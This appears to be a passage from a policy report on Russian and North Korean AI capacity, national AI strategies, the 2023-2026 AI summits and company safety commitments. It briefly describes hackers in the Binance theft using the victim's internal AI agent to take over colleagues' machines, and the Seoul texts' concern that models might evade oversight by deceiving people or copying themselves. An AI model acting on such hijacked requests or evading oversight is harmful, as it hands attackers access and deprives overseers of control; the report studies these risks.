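An H100, the Nvidia chip that Sber recommends for running the model, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Two thousand of them, or 250 servers, could finish the run in about ten weeks. Experiments, failed runs and later training would add to this. Sber has not said which chips it used, and its recommendation, which is meant for users anywhere, does not prove that the bank owns H100s. Still, the calculation shows that sanctions would have to stop very small shipments to prevent training on this scale. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 5 to 50 times as many chips. Sanctions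 are a much more serious obstacle at that scale.

Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) cites expert estimates that developing Sber's model costs 4 to 6 billion roubles (very roughly $50 million to $70 million), which a large state bank can afford every year.

Russia may find people harder to replace than chips. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, told parliament in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's IT workforce, had left the country that year, although most still worked for Russian companies. In 2024, Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to local investors and kept a group of more than a thousand staff. That group, now called Nebius, rents out AI computing power to customers such as Microsoft, so some of Russia's best infrastructure engineers now support American AI development.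 Nobody has published a good count of how many leading AI researchers left Russia or came back.

Russia's state targets for AI are modest by American standards. The national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin revised in February 2024, sets a target of at least one exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) of supercomputing power by 2030. About 1,000 H100 chips would provide that at the low numerical precision used for AI training, and about 15,000 at the high precision used for supercomputer rankings. The strategy also sets a target for organisations to spend 850 billion roubles (about $10 billion) a year on AI by 2030, most of it on using AI. Meta alone invested around $70 billion in capital projects in 2025. Total Russian state spending on AI is hard to establish because much of the defence budget is secret.

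Moscow hopes that partners will make up some of the difference. In December 2024 Putin announced an AI alliance with organisations from other members of BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa. A few weeks later he told the government and Sber to develop cooperation with China, and Sber said it planned joint research with Chinese scientists. However, Sber is under US blocking sanctions, which gives Chinese companies with American customers a reason to avoid working with it. Work that Alibaba and DeepSeek had already published openly is the most visible Chinese contribution to Russian models, and using it required no cooperation.

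### Drones, targeting and propaganda

Russia uses AI most visibly in its war against Ukraine, where jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In assisted targeting, the pilot picks a target on the video feed and software then keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the hit rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Russia has the same incentive to use it, and the makers of its Lancet attack drone have advertised automatic target recognition for years. Both armies also fly drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which defeats jamming without any AI.

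A fully autonomous weapon would search an area and choose a target without human help. The best-known Russian candidate is the V2U drone. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that the V2U could find and select targets on its own, and that it carried a small Nvidia Jetson computer on a Chinese-made board. Captured parts can show that a drone has the cameras and processing power for this, but not how often a V2U has attacked something that no Russian had chosen beforehand, and Ukraine has an interest in stressing the threat. The account is also eighteen months old, a long time in this war. Assisted targeting is well documented, while fully autonomous attacks by Russia are plausible but have much less evidence behind them.

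The difference can be just a software setting, so an inspector who examined the drone might not be able to tell which kind it was. A cap on training compute would not affect these weapons either, because their models are tiny by frontier standards and run on a computer that fits in a hand.

Russian officials endorse human control in other settings. Shadayev was among the first to sign a manifesto at AI Journey. Under its terms, according to ITWeb, a person sets an AI agent's goal, grants its permissions and can stop it. However, the manifesto covers software development, and Russia has voted against United Nations resolutions on autonomous weapons.

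AI has also made propaganda easier to produce. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X. It said a Russian intelligence officer and staff of the state broadcaster RT had run them using AI-generated American personas. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported that Russian operators were using its models to write comments and translate articles, but that few real people had engaged with the results. Such campaigns still have to find an audience, which has always been harder than producing text.

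Pro-Russian propaganda might reach people through chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network, 33 per cent of the time. The network had published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently written more for search engines and AI companies' data collectors than for readers. Later in 2025, researchers writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* put the figure at 5 per cent and found that chatbots cited the network mainly on obscure subjects with few other sources. The results differ partly because the two groups chose different questions, and the lower figure is probably closer to what ordinary users would see.

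### What Russia could do from outside an agreement

Russia could not train a frontier model soon, but it might later if an agreement kept the frontier where it is now. In three years, a training run matching today's largest would need only about 3,700 chips, even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress in Barnett's estimates. The Indian shipments alone may have contained more chips than that, although they are older and slower than the ones in today's largest clusters. Russian developers would also need to learn about the better algorithms, which would be easy if researchers elsewhere kept publishing them.

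Until then Russia depends on other countries' chips and published models. If the United States and China both joined an agreement, tracked new chips and stopped releasing frontier weights, Russia would lose most of its supply of both. Russia has plenty of electricity and could still host developers who wanted to escape the rules, but they would have to bring their own hardware, so chip tracking would be the main defence against this too. If China stayed out, Russia could go on downloading Chinese models, but China's absence would be a larger problem for the agreement than Russia's access to them.

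Russia's diplomatic position is stronger than its technical one. As a permanent member of the Security Council, it could veto any enforcement action there. It can also block decisions in forums that work by consensus, including the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states have discussed autonomous weapons. It has no veto in the General Assembly, and it cannot prevent the United States and China from making their own agreement. An agreement to limit AI could therefore start without Russia if its drafters avoided bodies where a single state can block a decision. Leaving Russia out for more than a few years would be risky.

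### What outsiders know about North Korea

North Korea publishes some AI research. Hyuk Kim, writing for the website 38 North in January 2024, found papers on face-mask detection, nuclear reactor safety and war-game simulation, some written with scholars in China. The papers show that North Korean universities have competent researchers who follow the field. None of the papers describes anything like a frontier model, though a secret programme would not appear in journals.

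State media have made bolder claims about drones. They reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI, and in September 2025 that he had ordered faster work on AI for unmanned weapons. The reports included photographs of explosions but no technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether the drones recognise targets or only follow a programmed route. Kim attended another drone exhibition on 29 October 2026, according to a photo caption in Associated Press' *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe* (2026). The caption does not mention AI. Russia is a likely source of help, since North Korean troops have fought on its side, and Ukraine's intelligence chief said in 2025 that Russia had agreed to help North Korea build long-range attack drones.

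The evidence is better on the thousands of North Koreans who take remote IT jobs abroad under false identities. A worker applies with a stolen or borrowed identity and often an AI-edited photograph. The employer mails a laptop to an accomplice in the United States, and the worker controls it from overseas. In June 2025 the Justice Department said its agents had searched 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. UN investigators estimated that the workers earned $250 million to $600 million a year for the regime.

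Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives had used its Claude model to pass interviews and keep jobs at large American companies, though they seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without help. The regime used to spend years training such people, which limited their number, and Anthropic argued that AI had removed this limit. Google and OpenAI have described similar use of their models. Each company sees only its own customers, and none can say how many operatives have moved to open models, which nobody can monitor.

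### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI blamed a North Korean state hacking group it calls TraderTraitor. *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* (Stone, 2026) reports that the tracing company TRM Labs had already reached the same view with "high confidence". The FBI also blames the group for stealing $1.5 billion from the Bybit exchange in 2025. US agencies say that stolen cryptocurrency helps pay for North Korea's weapons.

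Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, called the accusation "a trite provocation". The Associated Press reports that North Korea has denied most of the attacks linked to it (Kim and Kim, 2026). The attribution is probably right, since the FBI and a private tracing firm agree on it and the group usually gains access through a fake recruiter, as happened in this case.

Binance published its account on 3 November. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) both set it out:

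- In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a search advertisement and installed a doctored version of a common programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the team.
- In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, had two interviews with a fictitious company. The interviewers gave this engineer an "assignment" to download onto a work computer, and it contained malicious code.
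- On 20 October, the hackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers, including the one from June.
- On 29 October, they logged on to one of those machines with credentials from the other and ran a script that emptied the wallets. The first 233 million units of the currency XRP left within four minutes.

The hackers therefore used AI in at least one part of the theft, and the tool belonged to the victim. Binance has not said publicly what the tool was or what the hackers had it do. It could have been an agent with permission to work on colleagues' machines, which would carry out requests from anyone who controlled an employee's account.

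Commentators disagree about whether the attackers also used their own AI. Lee Kwang-wook, a South Korean lawyer, thought it likely in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026) simply because the target was so well defended, but he wrote the day before Binance published its account. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said of the theft that AI makes hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagreed, arguing in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step was classic hacking and that "none of it required a model".

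Zhao has a reason to blame a new technology for an old kind of failure, and Segal's company sells a product that watches video calls for suspicious activity. Segal has the better case on the published facts. The thieves could have used a model to write the malware or the interviewers' messages, and it might have left no trace, but Binance's account explains how they succeeded without one. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes thousands of seemingly automated transfers after the theft, which an ordinary script could also make. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) discusses AI mainly as something that will soon speed up such attacks.

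### What North Korea could do from outside an agreement

North Korea could find the money and electricity to train an advanced model. If it managed to launder a tenth of the Binance haul, it could buy about 20,000 H100s at $30,000 each, a typical price when they were new. A cluster of that size draws about 25 megawatts, and in a year it would use less than 1 per cent of the electricity that South Korea estimates the North generates. But North Korea would have to smuggle in thousands of servers and keep them running, and the site would be conspicuous in a country that is mostly dark at night. It also has no known team with experience of training large models. Renting computing power abroad under false names would be easier, and its IT workers already know how to pose as foreign customers. There is no good public evidence that the regime has tried either approach.

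Downloading a model is far easier. Sber's GigaChat 4 runs on two servers with eight H100s each, and the company's smaller model runs on a single chip. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which completed several multi-stage attacks in security tests, is also free to download. No agreement can recall models that have already been released, but one could stop the release of stronger models.

A state that could no longer download the best models would have more reason to steal them, and North Korea is unusually well placed to do that. AI companies also employ engineers who look for new jobs, download coding exercises and work with internal AI agents. A model's weights take longer to copy than cryptocurrency takes to move, but they would fit on a portable drive. The thefts described above were all of money, so it is unclear whether Pyongyang wants weights or could get past a leading laboratory's defences. If it stole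 them, it would need only a few servers to run them. An agreement that concentrated the most dangerous models in a few places would therefore have to protect those places against North Korea, whether or not North Korea had signed.

North Korea has little power to block an agreement on AI unless the drafters adopt rules that give it a veto. It belongs to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where any one member can block a decision. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. North Korea, one of the 44, has never signed it, and Russia, another of them, withdrew its ratification in 2023.

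Russia can also protect North Korea from scrutiny. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had investigated North Korean sanctions evasion, including cryptocurrency thefts and the IT workers, for almost fifteen years. Eleven governments, among them the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring group that October. It publishes similar reports but has no UN mandate, so China and Russia can dismiss its findings as those of one side.

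## What each government says advanced AI is for

Governments write national AI strategies partly to win budgets, investors and votes, so the strategies are imperfect evidence of what leaders want. They are still the best public record of the aims a government will officially endorse. Most cover AI in general and contain little about the most capable models.

| | Stated purpose | Who should benefit | What counts as success | Loss of human control |
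|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Global dominance" in AI | The American people | Staying ahead of every rival | A research topic in one plan, absent from the next |
| China | An "international public good"; at home, the "commanding heights" of applied AI | Humanity; at home, China's economy and people | Smart devices and AI agents at over 90 per cent adoption by 2030 | In diplomatic and technical texts, absent from the main domestic programme |
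| Russia | "Well-being and quality of life" | Russia's population, state and economy | Targets for spending, computing power and public trust by 2030 | Barely treated |
| European Union | "Human-centric and trustworthy" AI | People in the EU | 75 per cent of companies using cloud services, data analysis or AI by 2030 | A risk that makers of the largest models must assess |
| India | "AI for All" | Indians, above all those whom earlier technology passed by | Cheap access to computing power, and uses in farming, health and education | A listed risk without binding rules |

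### Dominance, diffusion and protection

The United States aims to be first in advanced AI. Donald Trump opens the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". His January 2025 order, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, presents dominance as a means to human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. But the plan gives no test for when the United States would have won and does not describe what it would do differently afterwards.

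The Genesis Mission has more concrete goals. In *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), Trump compared the project to the Manhattan Project and told the energy department to build a platform for training scientific AI models on federal data, "for the benefit of our Nation". The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems for the project to work on, in fields such as fusion and semiconductors, and must report every year on scientific advances, publications and prototypes. The order includes a clause on finding opportunities for international scientific collaboration but doesn't mention losing control of AI.

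The Action Plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends research on interpretability and control. Its main reason is that the armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems. Better control would therefore let the government use AI more widely, and the plan does not suggest holding back until researchers achieve it.

American documents from 2026 add security tasks without changing the stated purpose of AI. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises an order of 2 June that is unusual in dealing specifically with advanced AI. The order's aims include strengthening cyber defences and keeping American technology from foreign adversaries. A directive on military and intelligence uses followed the same month. According to the White House's *President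 Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), commanders and agency heads "remain accountable" for meeting the directive's obligations. This establishes who is responsible, but not whether anyone could stop a system that had escaped control.

On 29 September, Trump and senior figures from six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", but the new term keeps the old legal definition for now (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). An American proposal about "super intelligence"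 could therefore concern any AI.

China's government describes AI differently to foreigners and to its own officials. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, launched in Shanghai in July 2025, presents AI as a possible "international public good" that benefits humanity. A month later, in its "AI Plus" programme, the State Council told ministries and provinces to get AI into research, industry, consumer goods, welfare and government. The programme aims for 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan go further and call for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications.

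That phrase is as competitive as anything in the American plan, though it is more about using AI than inventing it. The American government wants foreign users to depend on its technology, much as Beijing does with open models. The White House's summary page, *AI Action Plan*, predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the benefits.

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative asks developers to keep AI under human control at all times, and the technical framework of 2024 and 2025 discusses AI seizing control. The AI Plus programme instead warns about opaque models, hallucinations and discrimination, so local officials trying to meet its targets have little reason to think about losing control of AI.

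The goals of Russia's strategy, which Putin first approved in 2019, are the "well-being and quality of life" of the population, national security and law and order, and a competitive economy with leading positions in AI worldwide. The strategy sets targets for computing and spending, and also aims to raise the share of citizens who trust AI from 55 per cent in 2022 to 80 per cent in 2030. The 2019 text acknowledged that a general, human-like AI might bring harm as well as good, but attributed the harm to social and technological change. It's odd to make trust a target in its own right, since people should trust AI more only if it becomes more trustworthy.

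Under Article 1 of the European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, the purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Companies that train the largest models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that the European Commission published in 2025 to help them comply lists loss of control as one of four such risks. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and so accepted a European duty on loss of control that their own government's strategy doesn't contain. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, where rival powers may most want limits.

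India's slogan since 2018 has been "AI for All". Its government subsidises computing power for start-ups and researchers, and judges AI mainly by whether it reaches farmers, patients and people who speak languages other than English. Its governance guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, but one of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". India's main fear is that other countries will build the technology and Indians will only rent it. A cap on training runs could make that dependence permanent, so an Indian government would probably want guaranteed access to advanced models in return for accepting a cap.

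### What "safe", "beneficial" and "human-centred" mean

Not every governing text contains these three words. The Genesis Mission order contains neither "safe" nor "human". Governments often mean different things by the words they share.

"Safe" in the recent American texts mostly means secure against thieves, hackers and foreign powers. In EU law it means that a product does not injure people or violate their rights. The Russian word *bezopasnost* and the Chinese *anquan* also mean security, and both governments count political stability as part of it. APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026) paraphrases Zhuang Rongwen, who heads China's internet regulator, as calling for AI that is "open, safe and people-centered". His agency also runs online censorship, and by its standard a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings is safer. An American official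 might cite the same refusal as proof that Chinese AI is dangerous.

The word "beneficial" doesn't specify who benefits. The United States promises AI's benefits to the American people and Russia promises them to its own population, while China promises them to humanity in its foreign-policy texts. These promises can be compatible, since a cancer drug discovered by an American AI system can also treat patients in Shanghai and Moscow. But only one country can be dominant. A joint promise of "beneficial AI" would commit the United States to very little unless it also specified whether being ahead counts as a benefit.

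The meaning of "human-centred" varies most. European law ties it to individual rights that people can enforce in court. Chinese officials often say "people-centred", a Party phrase about delivering prosperity to the whole population. Li Lecheng, China's industry minister, used it in July 2026 for an agreement on modernising old industries and giving small firms simple digital tools, according to Xinhua's *APEC ministerial meeting adopts Chengdu Statement on digital technologies, AI* (2026). Russia's 2021 AI ethics code lists a "human-centred and humanistic approach" as its first principle.

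Police use of live facial recognition shows how differently governments interpret "human-centred" AI. The EU's AI Act bans it in public places, with narrow exceptions. Chinese police use facial recognition widely, and Moscow's police used it in 2019 to find and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a peaceful one-man protest on the metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights. If the EU, China and Russia can all call their policies "human-centred", a joint text that doesn't define the term would rule out almost nothing.

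### The nearest things to a common text

As of early December 2026, the United States, China and Russia do not appear to have stated a common purpose for advanced AI in any text, though several texts come close enough to need checking.

The oldest shared text is from the G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019, which Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin all attended. The leaders committed to a "human-centered approach to AI" and welcomed a set of non-binding principles. The European Union and India did too, so all five parties compared here have endorsed the same text on AI. Under the principles, developers should respect "democratic values". China and Russia accepted this wording without any visible effect on their policy. The principles predate the models that now worry governments, and they don't mention AI that exceeds human ability.

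The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote in 2024, but they cover only civilian AI and concentrate on development. The summit declarations since 2023 create no legal duties and set no purpose specific to advanced AI. They include the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which both the United States and China endorsed. In July 2025, the BRICS members, which include China, Russia and India but not the United States, issued a statement on AI governance.

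The closest recent candidate for a shared statement of purpose comes from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States, China and Russia. Its AI Initiative, which leaders adopted in South Korea on 1 November 2025, states a purpose in its "shared vision" of AI as "a catalyst for economic growth" (APEC, 2025). The initiative contains voluntary commitments to spread AI skills, encourage investment in data centres and share good practice, and it acknowledges members' "different approaches" to AI policy. Its one mention of a "human-centered" approach concerns jobs, education and training. It does not cover frontier models, military uses or loss of control, so a government could carry it out in full while racing to build superintelligence. GDN Online reported that Trump had left before the summit began.

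A year later, two days before APEC's leaders ended their meeting in Shenzhen, the Chinese chair of the senior officials, Chen Xu, said that members had reached an important consensus on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). The leaders' main text shows little of that consensus. APEC (2026) promised "human-centric innovation" in "digital and emerging technologies" for "the benefit of all our peoples", and the passage on those technologies names AI only in the title of the previous year's initiative. The leaders also adopted a separate statement about using such technologies for jobs and growth, which Xinhua published as *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026).

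These texts suggest that the three governments can agree on a purpose when it is economic growth and costs them nothing.

### Whether purpose has to come before rules

Settling the purpose first matters partly because rules need interpreting. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states must read a treaty in the light of its "object and purpose". Suppose a treaty capped training runs and a developer reached the same capability by running a smaller model for longer. If the parties had agreed that the aim was to prevent uncontrollable AI, they could say this broke the spirit of the treaty and amend the text. If one party thought the aim was to preserve the existing balance of power, it might not object.

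A cap on compute would also need frequent revision, and the ozone agreements are a good precedent. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to protect the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. They set the first limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later and tightened them repeatedly as the science improved. The agreed purpose gave them a standard for judging when the limits were too weak.

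The main objection is that enemies have often limited weapons while wanting opposite things. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that potential enemies can cooperate on military matters because they share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, though none of them had given up its wider aims.

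Agreements signed in Moscow in May 1972 allow an unusually direct comparison between arms limits and a statement of principles. On 26 May, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim freeze on missile launchers. Three days later they signed the Basic Principles, a joint statement on how the two powers should behave, which renounced efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" over each other. The statement had little effect. The two governments interpreted it differently, and in October 1973 the United States put its nuclear forces on alert during a confrontation over the Middle East. The missile treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, despite one serious Soviet violation, a radar in Siberia.

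The limits lasted longer partly because each side could count the other's silos and radars from space. The Biological Weapons Convention, also of 1972, had no inspections, and its noble purpose did not make up for their absence. Its parties agreed, "for the sake of all mankind", to exclude the use of germs as weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after joining.

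The reply is strong against the claim that rivals must share a vision of the future before they can agree on anything. It is weaker against the narrower claim that they must agree on what they are trying to prevent. Nixon and Brezhnev both knew what a nuclear war would do. American and Chinese officials have no comparable AI event to point to, and the American strategy treats loss of control mainly as a research problem. Missile limits also did little harm to either economy, while a limit on advanced AI might reduce the growth both countries have promised their citizens.

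States need different degrees of agreement on purpose depending on what they want to do together. To report incidents to each other, they need only regard the same events as dangerous. To cap development, they would have to agree that some systems are too dangerous for anyone to build, including themselves. To build advanced AI jointly, they would have to decide what it should do and who would control it, and their existing strategies conflict on both questions.

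## The AI summits and the scientific talks, 2023 to 2026

Since November 2023, governments have held four summits on AI, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The first was about the dangers of the most capable models, and the fourth was mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Each produced at least one political declaration, and the signatories changed each time:

| Declaration | Signatories | United States | Britain | China | Russia |
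|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

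North Korea signed none of them.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park and limited it to about 100 people. He invited China, which annoyed some British politicians. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, defended the invitation, arguing that Britain could not protect its public "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech" (VOA, *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*). China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who offered to "enhance dialogue and communication" on AI safety and complained that the technology was unexplainable, the San Juan Daily Star reported.

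The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) acknowledges the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and it treats loss of control as a problem of aligning AI with human intent. The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop their own domestic policies, which could differ, but they set no limits. This is the only declaration in the series in which the United States and China both acknowledged a risk of catastrophe.

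The Seoul summit six months later was more specific, but China did not sign its texts. The G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Singapore and South Korea issued the leaders' declaration. A larger group of ministers then described two kinds of risk. A model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying and adapting itself without permission. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which reproduces all the texts, the ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

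Beijing's reasons for staying out are unclear. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, records only that China did not rule out taking part in future. The leaders promised to promote "democratic values", a phrase China had accepted at the G20 in 2019, so China may have objected more to where the text came from. A group of American allies and partners had written it, building on a G7 code of conduct.

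### Paris and New Delhi

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit. Emmanuel Macron used it to attract investment, and France announced commitments worth more than €109 billion, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research centre CSIS. Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries attended. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and help for developing countries. It commends the earlier summits for their work on safety but omits the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. The word "risk" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley Declaration and once in the Paris statement, where it concerns false information.

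Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American government gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette, though CSIS reports that the government disliked the emphasis on multilateral bodies and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Because Britain wanted a stronger text and the United States apparently wanted a weaker one, a single revision probably could not have satisfied both.

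Signing the Paris statement required very little of China. The statement promoted open models, which Chinese companies were already releasing, and contained no call for tests or limits. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) notes that it covered only civilian uses of AI, as did every summit in the series. Governments discuss military AI at separate meetings. Some European officials were so disappointed with the Paris summit that they told CSIS they might ask for the series to end.

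India held the next summit in New Delhi, the first in the global South. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the accompanying investment boost at $200 billion. The declaration covers cheaper access to AI, skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. The text, reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains "voluntary" ten times but never "risk" or "safe". It endorses "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI without defining those words. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

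The United States could therefore sign without changing its position. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. China also signed, although one participant found its attendance "almost nonexistent", according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The meeting fell in the week of Chinese New Year, which may explain the low attendance better than a lack of interest does.

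Russia did not join the summits until New Delhi, when Vladimir Putin sent a large delegation led by his economic aide, Maxim Oreshkin. A Kremlin source told reporters that the delegation would concentrate on "secure, trusted, and sovereign AI" and on partnerships within BRICS, according to the Nagaland Post (2026). "Sovereign" AI usually means models and computers that a country controls itself, so Russia was seeking independence from American suppliers as much as safety. Russia, Ukraine, the United States and China all endorsed the summit's declaration, which reflects how little it requires more than any new agreement among them.

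Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as its minister Albert Rösti announced in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the budget as about six million Swiss francs. Fabiola Giano​tti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will be responsible for the summit's two priorities, which are to use AI for innovation and social progress and to make its development and use reliable and responsible. The second priority could include frontier risks. But in October 2026 the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called India a key partner for Geneva and stressed fair access to AI's benefits, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). Much of the New Delhi agenda will therefore probably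 carry over.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made stricter promises than any government did during the summit series. In Seoul, 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, the thresholds at which it would consider those risks "intolerable", and how it would stay below those thresholds. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not reduce the risks enough, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. However, each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

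Zhipu was the only Chinese company in the first group. MLex (2025) reported that the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI and the American companies Nvidia and Magic joined just before the Paris summit. That brought the total to 20. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot had not joined.

Twelve of the 20 signatories published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by a non-profit that tests AI models, names six that had not: the three Chinese companies, France's Mistral, Inflection AI in the United States and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025, nine months after the deadline, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight companies that had not kept this part of the commitment, still including all three Chinese ones. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese institute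 that had not signed in Seoul, had published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The scores were low, and many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

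Zhipu waited two weeks before it published the weights of GLM-5.3. Because Zhipu had not published a threshold in advance, nobody outside the company can tell whether the release broke the Seoul promise or was a careful way of keeping it.

The frameworks have had more effect where lawmakers took them up. Stelling and colleagues point out that new legislation increasingly builds them into reporting requirements. The EU's code of practice for the largest models asks signatories for such a framework, and a California law passed in 2025 requires big developers to have one. No summit declaration obliged the EU or California to do this, but the rules were easier to write after a dozen companies had already agreed to the practice.

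### The network of safety institutes

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced one the same week. In Seoul, the leaders who signed the main declaration also said they aimed to create an international network of such bodies among "key partners".

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They ran a pilot exercise in which several institutes tested the same models, using British and Singaporean software. Such exercises are useful because a model's score can change with the instructions, tools and number of attempts that testers give it. If two institutes get different results from the same model, their governments may disagree about whether it is dangerous,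 even if they have no political differences.

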